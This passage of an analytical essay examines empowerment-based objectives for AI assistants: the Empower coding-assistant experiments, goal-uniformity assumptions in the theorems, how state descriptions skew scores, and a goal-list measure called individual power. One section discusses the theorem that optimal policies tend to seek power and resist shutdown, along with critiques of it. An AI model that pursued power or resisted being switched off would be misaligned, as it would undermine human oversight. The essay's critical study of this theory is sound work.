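Ellis and colleagues call the estimate rough and say that it works well in practice. But besides choice, it measures the model's uncertainty about the programmer's goal, because the model that supplies the probabilities is given the code but not the problem the code is meant to solve. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that when a person pursues each possible goal by a fixed method, all the information their actions generate is about which goal they have. A programmer who has read the problem may know exactly which line must come next, but the model will still give that line a low probability because it wasn't given the goal. So the assistant stops where it can no longer predict what the programmer is trying to do. This is close to goal inference with a rule for when to stop, and Ellis and colleagues do prompt the assistant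 to infer what the human wants next.

### Simulated programmers

The training data came from 4,138 questions on Codeforces, a programming competition site. A language model, Gemma-3-27B-it, wrote one solution to each, and Ellis and colleagues kept all the solutions, correct or not. They then tested the assistants on 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition problems, with Gemma playing the programmer. In each round the simulated programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion and then added up to 10 tokens. The table shows the share of problems solved with Empower, with the same model trained to propose the next 20 tokens of a solution, and with an untrained model limited to 10 tokens.

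| Assistant model | Empower | Trained on the next 20 tokens | Untrained, at most 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 6.2% |

Empower roughly doubled the success rate or did better in every row. The gains varied more when a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote the training solutions and simulated the programmer. Empower still had the highest success rate for all three assistants, but with Qwen3-8B it solved 21.8% of problems, compared with 19.8% for the untrained model, a gap of about one standard error. The simulated programmer also accepted the untrained model's short suggestions more often than Empower's.

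The original abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* gave an average gain of 192% over a trained baseline. The paper's tables show gains of between 31 and 191% over the 20-token baseline. The abstract no longer gave an average when the paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

In both versions of the simulation, the same model wrote the training solutions and played the programmer, so the assistant had learned the habits of the programmer it was helping. Real users would rarely match the training data so closely. No baseline had the programmer working alone, so the results don't show whether the assistant helped more or only interfered less.

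### Eighteen people

In the study with people, Ellis and colleagues had 18 participants each work on one of two short Python problems. One problem was to simulate a player walking across a grid with lava squares. Participants worked alone for 25 minutes, then spent 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants: Empower with the 4-bit threshold, and the untrained Llama-3.1-8B, limited to 20 tokens. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant came first. Ellis and colleagues chose this pair after participants in a pilot tended to prefer them.

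Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more than the other assistant (p = 0.015 on a one-sided test, or about 0.03 on a two-sided test). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.24). Participants accepted 8.08% of Empower's suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's. They also deleted less of the text they accepted from Empower, 9.56 characters per suggestion compared with 12.91.

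Empower made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, and they were about half as long, so participants accepted about 17 suggestions each from Empower and 21 from the other assistant. Empower's higher acceptance rate therefore means that people had fewer bad suggestions to reject, not that they got more text from the assistant. Ellis and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0002 for the difference in acceptance rate, which is about what a test would give if it treated every suggestion as independent. The suggestions came from only 18 people, so the real uncertainty is larger.

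Other work suggests that this kind of gain doesn't depend on empowerment. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, changed only how long a tool waited before making a suggestion. Over two months with professional developers, acceptance rose from 4.9% with no delay to 15.4% with a fixed delay and 18.6% with a delay that adapted to the developer. *From Guessing to Placeholding* (2026) describes an assistant that leaves placeholders for the programmer to fill in where the model is uncertain. Its threshold is based on the effort of editing wrong text. In a trial with 1.8 million user interactions, it cut editing actions and time by 31 to 37%. An assistant designed to save keystrokes thus leaves much the same gaps as one designed to empower, and users may well like both for the same reason.

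People's preference for an assistant is also weak evidence that it leaves them more control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of the chatbot Claude gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. Ellis and colleagues measured what participants accepted and enjoyed, but did not report whether participants solved more of the problem themselves with Empower or felt that they had made more of the decisions.

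### Predictable decisions that matter

Empower counts text as routine when a model can predict it. *HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) found that models are often uncertain about things that don't matter to the programmer, such as variable names and debug messages, and can be confident about things that do, such as a popular library function known to be unsuitable for a particular use. An assistant trained with Empower would therefore tend to stop at the variable name and fill in the library function.

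*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) had already tested a related idea with 30 programmers. They finished faster when the tokens that other programmers had tended to edit were highlighted, but highlighting the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability was no better than highlighting nothing. The highlights were on finished suggestions, so the result doesn't carry over directly to an assistant that stops early, but it is evidence against using a model's uncertainty to find where a programmer's attention is needed.

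HiLDe, built by Anaya González and colleagues, uses a second model to rate how much each alternative would change the program, and combines that rating with the uncertainty. It highlights the few places where a significant alternative exists and lets the programmer choose. In a study, 18 participants wrote code with significantly fewer security flaws than they did with an ordinary assistant. But somebody has to decide what counts as significant. HiLDe's definition includes security, efficiency and robustness but treats style as minor, and a programmer who cares about readable code may disagree. Empower also relies on such a judgement, though not openly, because its threshold treats rare choices as the significant ones.

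HiLDe can also show programmers options they didn't know about, while Empower only shortens their typing. This omission is surprising, since the case for empowerment is that people should have more futures to choose from. It happens because Empower looks one step ahead at what people already write.

The problem is larger for agents that write whole features. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a man building a system to manage conference papers. An ordinary agent writes a long plan in which authors cannot see who reviewed their papers. He approves it without noticing that he could also hide the authors' names from the reviewers. The agent's choice is common, so it would probably pass a test of predictability. The paper's tool, Aporia, asks yes-or-no questions about such choices, records the answers and writes tests for them. In a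 study with 14 programmers, participants understood the code more accurately with Aporia than with an ordinary planning agent.

On complex tasks, Anthropic's Claude Code already pauses to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. It is harder to know whether it asks at the right points. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field has no principled way for agents to find the points where people would want control, and proposes comparing an agent's stopping points with those an expert would choose.

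A closer approximation to empowerment might help. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates effective empowerment in text over many steps. Its method learns to treat different wordings of the same situation as one state, so a change of phrasing counts for little. In simple games where the true values could be computed, the estimates ranked states in nearly the same order as the true values (correlations of 0.80 to 0.94). But the paper measures the agents' own empowerment, and using the method to train an assistant to raise a person's empowerment would be a further step.

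### Programmers with unusual habits

According to the plain-language summary of the ICML version, the assistant learns from text "it is confident every human would write". In practice, that confidence comes from one language model and reflects the code that model was trained on. The study didn't compare participants by style, so any claim about how the rule affects programmers who write differently from most people is an inference.

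A programmer may start nearly every file with her own block of boilerplate. If she writes it 99 times in 100, she is barely making a decision, and the choice carries about 0.08 bits. But if the model gives the block a probability of 1%, it scores 6.64 bits, well above either threshold. The assistant therefore treats the boilerplate as an important choice and leaves her to type it, though it would complete the opening for a colleague who starts files the usual way.

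She may also have the opposite problem. When nothing in the file yet shows her style, the model gives the usual continuation a high probability, so the assistant suggests it. She then has to read and reject text that her colleague would accept, or accept it and write a little more like everyone else. Training also favors the usual style, because unusual passages exceed the threshold early and give the assistant little text to learn from.

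There is some evidence of such a gap in ordinary writing assistants. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) compared Indian and American writers. Both groups wrote faster with suggestions, but the Indian writers accepted more of them to achieve similar gains. The assistant in that study didn't use Empower's stopping rule. The rule might reduce the harm, because the assistant would make fewer suggestions to people whose writing it can't predict, but those people would still get less help.

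The difference between the two programmers comes from the model that supplies the probabilities, so changing the threshold would not remove it. Ellis and colleagues expect developers to configure this model for each domain. A developer could go further and train it on one person's files. The assistant would then treat her opening block as routine and write it for her, and it would keep doing so after she had begun to wonder whether there was a better way to start a file.

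## The assumption that every goal is equally likely

More influence over what happens next helps a person only if it extends to things they care about. An assistant that maximises empowerment doesn't estimate what those things are, so its designers need some other reason to expect that more influence will help the person succeed. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives one, a theorem linking effective empowerment to the reward a person can expect. The theorem assumes that the person could have any goal and that all goals are equally likely.

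### A floor under the average reward

The theorem treats a goal as a reward function over states. The researchers suppose that the person's goal comes at random from some spread of possible goals, and they write J for the reward the person earns on average over that whole spread while working alongside the assistant. For a long enough horizon, meaning a discount rate close enough to 1, they prove that

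√E ≤ (β/e) · J

Here E is effective empowerment in natural units (one bit is 0.69), e is the constant 2.718, and J lies between 0 and 1. The number β describes how consistently the person picks actions that serve their goal. At β = 0 they act at random, and as β rises they become more likely to choose better actions.

The inequality guarantees that the average reward, J, is at least (e/β) · √E. For a person with β at 5, one bit of effective empowerment guarantees a J of at least 0.45. An assistant that raises E raises this lower bound, but J may already be well above it and need not change. For a given E, the bound is lowest for the people who pursue their goals most consistently, and with β at 50, one bit guarantees a J of only 0.045.

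The theorem rests on two named assumptions. *Skill coverage* is the assumption that every goal, meaning every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among all the states, is equally likely, so no state is more likely to matter to the person than any other. *Ergodicity* is the assumption that the person could reach every state of the world with unlimited time. Song and colleagues, who adapt the theorem to language-model agents, list the rule by which the person chooses actions as a third assumption.

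### What the proof does with them

A person's action today can help an observer predict the distant future, either by changing that future or by revealing a goal that will keep shaping what the person does. In an ergodic world the direct effect fades. Someone who turns left this morning instead of right could still be anywhere in a year. After long enough, today's action helps predict where the person will be only because it is evidence of what they want.

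The proof then limits how much actions can reveal about a goal. If every action served the goal equally well, the person would choose at random and reveal nothing, so the proof can bound the information by the reward the person gains over random behaviour. The proof uses skill coverage here. The researchers centre the evenly spread rewards on zero, so random behaviour earns nothing on average and the gain equals J.

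They add that the argument could work for other distributions of goals, but would then need a correction term favouring the states people are more likely to want. To write that term, a designer would have to know which states those are. This is a step back towards goal inference, even if the designer only needs to know what people in general want.

The formal ergodicity condition requires only that some pair of policies give the person a chance of reaching each state from the start, but the proof relies on the stronger condition that the effect of any early action eventually wears off. If a person starts in front of two one-way doors, they can reach either room, so the formal condition holds. Someone with β at 1 chooses between the doors almost at random, but the choice permanently determines where they end up, so their effective empowerment is about one bit. The theorem would then imply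 that 0.83 is at most 0.37 times J, which is impossible because J cannot exceed 1. This counterexample is an inference from the published proof. It suggests that the theorem should be read as covering only worlds where people can undo what they do, which leaves out many of the choices that matter most to them.

### Two doors and four rooms

Suppose an assistant in a hall can open one of two doors. Door A leads to rooms 1, 2 and 3, and door B leads only to room 4. Counting the rooms each door leads to gives A a score of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and B a score of zero. The table shows how often each door lets people reach the room they want.

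| What people in the hall want | Door A | Door B |
|---|---|---|
| Each room equally often | 75% | 25% |
| Room 4 for 80% of them, the others evenly | 20% | 80% |
| Room 4 only | 0% | 100% |

Each door's score is the same in every row. Opening A is the better policy as long as fewer than half of the people want room 4, but counting rooms can't show whether that is the case.

Even in the first row, 75% is an average. The researchers offer three readings of the spread of goals: uncertainty about one person's goal, a population of people with different goals, or a set of skills that one person may try to carry out. In a population, the average means that three in four people get their room. Under uncertainty about one person, the assistant is making a good bet, but a person who wants room 4 still doesn't get it. Only someone who wants each room equally often gets the room they want 75% of the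 time. A lower bound on J therefore guarantees nothing to a particular person with a settled goal.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also use an even spread of goals. They describe it as a designer's or observer's ignorance of which goal a person holds, unless there are records from which to estimate how common each goal is. Ignorance may be a good reason for an assistant to start with even odds, but room 4 is just as popular whether or not the assistant knows it. Even odds over states also depend on how the designer divides the world into states, so a designer who listed each chair in room 4 separately would get different odds.

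In 2026, three of the five researchers behind the 2024 theorem worked with Catherine Ji on results that make the dependence on even odds explicit. They consider an agent that has learned a set of behaviours, then finds out its reward and picks the best behaviour for it. They assume that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same bell curve, so again no state is favoured. They prove that the average reward from the best behaviour is then at least about half the information, in natural units, that the choice of behaviour gives about where the agent ends up.

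If rewards do not vary evenly, the guaranteed reward shrinks. Its size depends on the combination of states whose value varies least from one possible goal to another. If rooms 1 and 2 have the same value under every possible goal, the guaranteed reward falls to zero, although the actual reward may still be high. In the most extreme case Ji and colleagues construct, the actual gain is zero as well. Adding rooms can raise the agent's empowerment as high as one likes, but its reward depends only on things that its choice of room doesn't affect.

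They also warn that the guarantee does not rank situations, even when all goals are equally likely. In one of their examples, an agent can reliably reach either of two outcomes, or can aim at any of three but often hits the wrong one. The three unreliable outcomes give a higher average reward, even though the two reliable ones carry more information.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example closer to assistance. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The assistant can either make the person's moves towards the goals work or give them a board of seven on-off switches unrelated to any goal. The working moves give the person 3.70 bits of empowerment and the board gives 9 bits, so an assistant that maximises empowerment hands over the board and blocks all four goals. The board might be a reasonable choice if every pattern of switches were as likely a goal as anything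 else. It is a bad choice because people want so few of the states in a detailed model of the world.

### Most goals, by what count

There is another well-known argument that options are useful whatever one wants. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tested the worry that highly capable AI systems would seek power and resist being switched off. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, they proved that for most reward functions, the best policy keeps options open. Their result concerns what an AI system would do for itself, but a supporter of empowerment could use it to argue that an assistant that doesn't know a person's goal should provide options, since options serve most goals.

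The theorem requires a kind of symmetry between the futures behind two actions. Some swap of states must turn every future in the smaller set into a future in the larger one. The two doors meet this condition because swapping rooms 1 and 4 turns the one future behind B into one of the three behind A.

The proof pairs each reward function that favours door B with one that favours door A. If room 4 is worth more to someone than any other room, B is the better door for them. Swapping the rewards of rooms 1 and 4 makes A the better door. B therefore cannot be the better door for a majority of reward functions. For example, rewards of 10, 5, 3 and 2 can be assigned to the four rooms in 24 ways. The 10 is behind A in 18 of them and behind B in 6.

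"Most" thus means most of the ways of rearranging a given set of rewards over the states, with each arrangement counted once. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that some arrangements may be more likely in practice than others and that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Their measure of power averages how well an agent could do across a distribution of goals, so it also depends on which distribution is used. For example, if the only goal in the distribution is to be switched off, the agent has the most power by this measure when it is switched off.

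The count also stays the same when people's goals are known. If everybody in the hall wants room 4, it is still 18 to 6 for door A, because it covers every rearrangement of their wants. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises this objection to using the theorem to predict what AI systems will do. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. One of the two possible arrangements of those values favours robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would multiply the arrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one.

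Thorstad's other example is Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which an agent might, for instance, count sheep forever. If the network is large enough, then for most goals the best choice is to enter Dreamland and stay there. One could accept that conclusion, which would mean a dangerous agent is easy to divert. One could also reply that a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but accepting it means giving up on counting states.

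Thorstad doesn't discuss assistants, but his objection seems to apply to them too, perhaps with more force. The goals of a future AI system are uncertain, and counting every possible goal equally is at least an attempt to describe that uncertainty. People's goals, however, can already be observed. Most people want food, company and a place to sleep, and few want their furniture in any particular one of its million possible arrangements. Turner and colleagues' result is a sound theorem about rearrangements, but an assistant's designer would have to show separately that the goals of the people it will serve are spread out in a similar way.

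### Serving the states people already choose

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also contains a reply to this kind of objection. The researchers say their objective empowers a person to reach "the desired states, not all states". On this view, the assumption that every goal is equally likely is used only to prove the theorem, and the objective the assistant maximises takes its weights from the person's own behaviour.

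This improves on counting rooms. In the corridor with the gym, the storerooms and the kitchen, it identified the one door the woman would use. But it does not always favour the states a person wants most. Suppose one woman visits the hall every day and the assistant has to choose one door to open. On most days she wants room 4, and on the rest she wants each of the other three equally often. If her room is shut, she stays in the hall, which also counts as a state. Her action determines where she ends up, so her effective empowerment is the entropy of her action.

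| Days on which she wants room 4 | Bits with A open | Bits with B open | Days served by A | Days served by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.00 | 0.81 | 75% | 25% |
| 80% | 1.04 | 0.72 | 20% | 80% |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1% | 99% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

Door A scores higher in every row but the last, where the two tie. With A open, her rare visits to three different rooms count as three different outcomes, whereas with B open she spends all those days in the hall, which counts as one. An assistant that maximises effective empowerment one day at a time would therefore open A for a woman who wants room 4 on 99 days in 100. No one has published this example, but the numbers follow from the formula. The woman's behaviour determines which states count, but the score then depends more on how many different states she reaches than on how often she reaches each one.

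The last row shows someone with a single settled aim, who scores zero whichever door is open, like the person who always headed for the kitchen. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude more generally that generating the most information and pursuing a goal are opposites, since one calls for randomness and the other avoids it. An assistant with this objective can therefore have little reason to help people who know what they want and consistently pursue it.

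Weights taken from present behaviour also reflect whatever caused that behaviour, such as the locked door that kept the woman from ever visiting the gym, and the records don't show those causes. Of two neighbours who never go to the swimming pool, one may dislike water, while the other uses a wheelchair and gave up swimming when the pool replaced its ramp with steps. Their records look the same, so an assistant that relied on them would see no gain for either in restoring the ramp. Philosophers call preferences that narrow to fit a lack of options *adaptive preferences*, and an objective that relies on present habits cannot distinguish them from other preferences.

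The researchers have a partial answer. In their theory, the person responds to what the assistant does. In their experiments, the assistant learns by trial and error instead of from old records alone, so it might restore the ramp by chance and learn its value. But the neighbour would have to notice the ramp before the assistant moved on, and a person who gave up on the pool years ago may not check. The coding assistant trained on finished programs can't learn this way, because it never sees what programmers would have done with a different assistant.

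A designer could instead count everything a person can reach. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* describes effective empowerment this way in its example of the agent with a key. The ramp would then count even if the neighbour had never used it. But each storeroom would also count as much as the pool, so the assistant would again treat every state as equally likely to be the one she wants.

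## Which futures count as different, and why moving about scores well

Each storeroom in the corridor counted as much as the kitchen because the model listed it as a separate state. If the designer had entered all three storerooms as "storage", they would have counted as one state. Any count of futures depends on the state description, which is the list of features a model uses to tell one situation from another.

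When Klyubin and colleagues measured the empowerment of simulated agents, they counted outcomes as different only if the agent's own sensors could tell them apart, so a box that the agent could push but not sense added nothing to its score. Reviewing this result in 2013, Salge, Glackin and Polani note that a sensor for the box only lets the agent tell apart outcomes that its actions could already produce. They add that a designer who wants an agent to concentrate on changing its location could calculate its empowerment from a location sensor alone. A person's senses take in far more than an assistant can model, so the designer of an assistant has to choose a shorter list of features, and that choice affects what help the person gets.

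### A traveller and a villager

Suppose a traveller can reach any of eight towns within a month, while a villager has to stay in one place. If the state description records only which town a person is in at the end of the month, the traveller has eight possible futures and the villager has one. The traveller's empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, and the villager's is zero.

Now suppose that the description records which project or relationship the person has brought about, and that a month is long enough for one. The villager knows everybody and could finish any one of 16, such as mending the hall roof, teaching a neighbour's child to read or ending a quarrel between two families. The traveller is a stranger everywhere and could manage one in each town. The villager now has 4 bits and the traveller 3, although the formula and what each person can do are the same as before.

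Adding detail does not settle who has more options. The table adds two descriptions, one of which sorts the projects into four kinds, all of which both people can manage. The other also records where the person sleeps. This adds options only for the traveller, who can choose among four inns in every town, while the villager sleeps at home.

| What the state records | Traveller | Villager |
|---|---|---|
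| Town | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Project | 3 bits | 4 bits |
| Kind of project | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Town, project and inn | 5 bits | 4 bits |

The example is invented, and with other numbers the villager could score lower on projects too. The choice of description also matters when an assistant serves only one person. Suppose the village workshop closes, which leaves the villager with 4 possible projects instead of 16. The assistant can either reopen the workshop or lend the villager a car, which brings seven other towns within reach, each with one possible project. If futures are described by town, the car gives the villager 3 bits and the workshop gives none. If they are described by project, the workshop gives 4 bits and the car 3.46. An assistant that describes futures by town will therefore lend the car, even though reopening the workshop would leave the villager with more possible projects.

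A useful description of the agent's state has to leave some things out. Salge, Glackin and Polani explain why with a grid-world agent. If its sensors also recorded every move it had made, each of its 3,125 possible sequences of five moves would lead to a different state. The agent would then have 11.6 bits of empowerment wherever it stood, even with walls on every side, so the score could no longer guide its moves. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods too knowing and powerful to find any structure in the world, and they describe the right level of detail as an open research question.

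### Nine bits of useless switches

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that we care whether a room is clean, not where each dust particle is, and they prove that empowerment can favour such irrelevant detail by an arbitrarily large margin. The switch board, which scored 9 bits against 3.70 for working moves, is one example.

In their construction, the person starts in a hub. There are four goals, each to reach a different room, and nobody can leave a room after entering it. At each of the three steps, the person can try to enter a room, flip one of the seven switches or wait. The assistant can either let the person into the rooms and freeze the switches, or let the switches work and block the rooms.

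If the switches work, the person can flip one of the seven switches or do nothing at each step, so there are eight distinguishable moves. Trying to enter a blocked room has the same result as doing nothing. Three steps give 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different paths, or log₂ 512 = 9 bits. If the rooms are open, the person can enter any of the four at the first, second or third step, which makes 12 paths, and staying in the hub throughout makes 13, or log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. Working switches score higher, although a person who heads for a particular room always gets there when the rooms are open and never does when the switches work.

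For N goals, m switches and T steps, the two scores are

switches: T · log₂(m + 1)  rooms: log₂(N·T + 1)

The switches score higher than the rooms whenever there are more switches than goals, however many steps the person has. The gap grows without limit as steps are added, because each extra step multiplies the number of paths through the m switches by m + 1 but adds only N paths to the rooms. With ten steps instead of three, the switches score 30 bits and the rooms 5.36. Adding switches also widens the gap, because it doesn't change the rooms' score. With 1,000 switches and three steps, the scores are 29.9 bits and 3.70.

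Part of this gap arises because Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole paths, while the original measure counts only final states. They don't calculate the original measure for this case, but it is simple to do. After three steps, up to three of the seven switches can be on, which gives 64 patterns, or 6 bits. The rooms give five final states, including the hub, or 2.32 bits. The switches still score higher, but their score can now never exceed one bit per switch, however many steps the person has.

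The construction forces a choice that a real assistant might not face, since in most houses the assistant could open the rooms and leave the switches alone. But assistants do have to choose how to spend time and money, and the problem is hard to fix because the gap can grow without limit. Du and colleagues add an ordinary reward to the empowerment term, and a designer could likewise add a fixed bonus for opening the rooms, but a large enough board would outweigh that bonus.

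Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say their result applies to earlier assistance methods that leave out the person's goals, including those that use effective empowerment. With effective empowerment, though, the result depends on how the person behaves. If they want each room equally often and never touch the switches, the rooms score 2 bits and the switches zero, so the assistant opens the rooms. If they start flipping switches because nothing else works, the assistant could favor the switches instead. Flipping them at random would raise their score to as much as 9 bits.

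The board also scores nothing if the state description leaves the switches out. The proposition thus describes what happens when a model includes much more than people care about. A model can also leave out things they do care about, as the map did for the villager.

### Why physical reach is easy to score

In most of the small worlds where researchers test these measures, a state consists largely of positions. The first maze that Klyubin and colleagues used had 100 cells, and the agent sensed only which cell it was in. Depending on its starting cell, its empowerment over five steps ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (about 46). Cells with higher empowerment tended to be closer, on average, to the rest of the maze.

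*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* reports much the same pattern for its three measures of choice. Cells away from the walls generally score high, and a dead end scores lowest. The researchers took this as a sign that the measures agree with an intuitive understanding of choice. They do agree in a grid, where an agent can do almost nothing but move. The formulas don't require a spatial environment, and the researchers also ran one test in a non-spatial one. But good results in mazes mainly show that a measure can detect freedom of movement.

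The substitute for empowerment used by Du and colleagues, the variance of final states, takes less computation but favours distance more directly. If a person is equally likely to end up 10 metres to either side of where they are now, the variance of their position is 100. The variance of a friendship scored from 0 to 1 can't exceed 0.25. A designer could rescale the numbers, but would then have to decide how many metres of movement should count as much as a friendship.

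Even with a better formula, some parts of a life are much easier to record than others. A phone or household robot can obtain a person's location, which doors are locked, what is in the calendar and how the heating is set. Devices already store each of these as a number or category, and it is clear when they change. An assistant can also collect thousands of examples of how a person's actions affect them. It is much harder to record whether a friend trusts someone, whether a quarrel is really over or how well a person plays the cello. Two people may disagree about such things, and there is often no particular moment when they change. To track them at all, an assistant might have to listen to conversations that people would rather keep private.

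Designers therefore have good reasons to leave such things out. Heitzig and Potham limit their measure to aspects of power that they believe a robot can infer robustly from its model of the world. They say the measure uses information about structure rather than meaning. This makes it easier to build, but keeping a promise and breaking it may differ very little in structure.

These habits of measurement appear to favour people who move about, though this is an inference, not a published finding. If a model records locations in detail and relationships barely at all, it will contain most of the traveller's options and few of the villager's. Effective empowerment makes the difference larger. A villager who could travel but chooses to stay has 3 bits under the original measure if the state records the town, but none under effective empowerment. An assistant whose records consisted mainly of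 conversations might have the opposite bias. Freedom of movement does matter to most people, especially those who have lost it, and an assistant that used a map would at least have a reason to restore the ramp at the swimming pool.

### Learning the description instead of choosing it

One reply is that a program can learn which features matter, so designers needn't list them by hand. Klyubin and colleagues tried an early version of this by simulating the evolution of an agent's sensors, with empowerment as the measure of fitness. The agent's environment was an endless grid with a marker substance that grew weaker with distance from the centre. Agents that started near the centre evolved sensors that located it fairly precisely. Those that started far away evolved something closer to a compass, which gave only a heading.

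Applied to people, this approach could give the traveller a map and the villager a list of projects, which seems fairer than using one description for both. But the simulation needed a small penalty for each sensor to prevent degenerate results, and someone had to choose its size. The descriptions were also fitted to the agent's starting point. A description fitted to the villager's present life might leave out the towns, so an assistant that relied on it would have no reason to lend the car if the villager wanted to leave.

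*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) examines a more recent method. An agent learns a set of distinct behaviours, and a network learns to predict which one the agent followed, given where it started and ended up. The network's internal summary of a state needs to keep only what helps with that prediction. Two places in a maze that differ only in wall colour can share a summary, because the colour doesn't affect what the agent can do next.

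Bastankhah and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the summaries ignore every feature that neither responds to the agent's actions nor alters their effects. They tested this by adding meaningless random features to three simulated environments, including a maze with two real coordinates and five random ones. Changing the real features produced roughly a thousand or more times as much variance in the learned summary as changing the random ones.

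This would remove a lot of clutter from an assistant's model. It might also help the villager, since a program that learned from rich enough observations could pick out a mended friendship that no designer had thought to list. However, the method keeps whatever the agent can control, whether or not anyone cares about it. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that one kind of summary keeps every difference between states that is relevant to control, provided that the world has no chance in it and any two states can both be reached from some common starting point in a set number of steps. The board of seven switches meets those conditions once the person has seven steps, so a program that met the theorem's assumptions would learn to distinguish all 128 patterns. The method also can't recover what the observations never contained, and the theory assumes that the agent observes the whole state.

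### Coarser descriptions and lists of goals

A designer could instead merge states that differ only in unimportant ways. If all the switch patterns counted as one state, the board would score zero and the assistant would open the rooms. But to merge the patterns, the designer has to know that nobody cares about the differences between them. Merging also reduced the villager's 16 projects to four kinds, but a villager who badly wanted to mend the hall roof would not regard mending a fence as the same outcome.

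Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) face this problem in a different setting in *What Is Worth Representing?*, which studies how an agent should build its own model of the world. They score a model by how many different future models the agent could reliably reach by editing it. An exact count treats two models as different even if they differ only in form and support the same behaviour. In their experiments, they therefore treat models as equivalent if an agent can achieve the same goals by planning with them. This removes differences that are only in form, but it requires a list of goals.

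They also ran an experiment in which 70 people worked out how the temperature, colour and weight of some flasks affected one another. At each step, participants chose to observe the flasks in coarse, medium or fine detail. Finer observations distinguished more values but were noisier. Participants chose medium detail 43% of the time, fine 38% and coarse 19%, and they chose medium more often over time. Those who chose it more often achieved somewhat more of the goals (a correlation of 0.24), while those who preferred fine detail achieved fewer. These correlations are weak, and the researchers don't treat them as proof that medium detail caused the success.

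The result suggests that people don't want the most detailed description available, which favours coarser ones. But the researchers had set the goals, such as bringing one flask's weight to a given level, and medium detail was enough for those goals. An assistant has no such goals to work from unless someone supplies them or it infers them from the person's behaviour. Choosing a coarser description therefore brings back the question of what the person wants, which empowerment was supposed to avoid, although it is easier to get a rough idea of what people in general want than to know one person's goal at a particular moment.

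The most direct reply is to count only the states people care about. A designer could take these from the person's own habits, as effective empowerment does, and accept that the habits may reflect past restrictions. Or the designer could write down a set of possible goals, as Heitzig and Potham do. They acknowledge in an appendix that such a list can distort the measure, because some goals come in many more variations than others. They give no example, but the two lives can serve as one. If "spend the summer in" followed by each of eight towns counts as eight goals, and "be a good neighbour" counts as one, the traveller scores higher again, this time because of how the designer divided up the goals.

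Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every state in the model as a possible goal, which avoids the need for a separate list. That prevents a designer from choosing goals to suit a preferred result, but the number of goals then depends on the model's level of detail. With one state for each pattern of switches, the seven-switch board would have 128 goals. Heitzig and Potham say that both the model's level of detail and the choice of goals could leave a system with a "convenient" but inaccurate picture, and they call for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

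## Counting attainable goals instead of reachable states

Individual power, a measure that Heitzig and Potham set out in August 2026, counts attainable goals instead of reachable states. It scores how reliably a person could attain each goal on a list of goals they might have, so a state that serves none of those goals adds nothing. If the four rooms are the only goals on the list, the board of seven switches adds nothing to the score, and the assistant opens the rooms. The result then depends heavily on how the formula adds up the goals and on who writes the list.

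### From capability to power

In this measure a goal is a set of states. The goal of being in the kitchen, for example, is the set of all states where the person is in the kitchen. For each state s and goal g, three rules give the person's *capability* C(s, g):

C(s, g) = 1 if s already satisfies g

C(s, g) = 0 if everything ends in s and s does not satisfy g

C(s, g) = γ × the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′, in every other case

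The average assumes that the person is pursuing g, while the assistant and everyone else act as the model predicts. The value is multiplied by the discount rate γ, a number below 1, for each step of delay. Capability is therefore the chance that the person would attain the goal if they tried, discounted for delay. If γ is 0.9, a kitchen that someone is sure to reach in three steps has a capability of 0.73. A kitchen one step away, behind a door that opens half the time and allows a single attempt, has a capability of 0.45.

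Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals on the list:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over every goal g, and ζ (zeta) is a number above 1. Heitzig and Potham recommend 2. Someone who can attain any of four goals with certainty has a sum of 4, or 2 bits. With ζ = 2, someone who can attain any of eight goals with probability ½ gets ¼ from each, for a sum of 2, or 1 bit.

The table applies the formula to the hall with buttons, ignoring delay and counting each room as one goal. When a button fails, the person ends up in one of the other rooms at random.

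| Buttons in the hall | Empowerment | Individual power, ζ = 1 | Individual power, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, buttons always work | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Two rooms, buttons always work | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Four rooms, buttons work 70% of the time | 0.64 bits | 1.49 bits | 0.97 bits |
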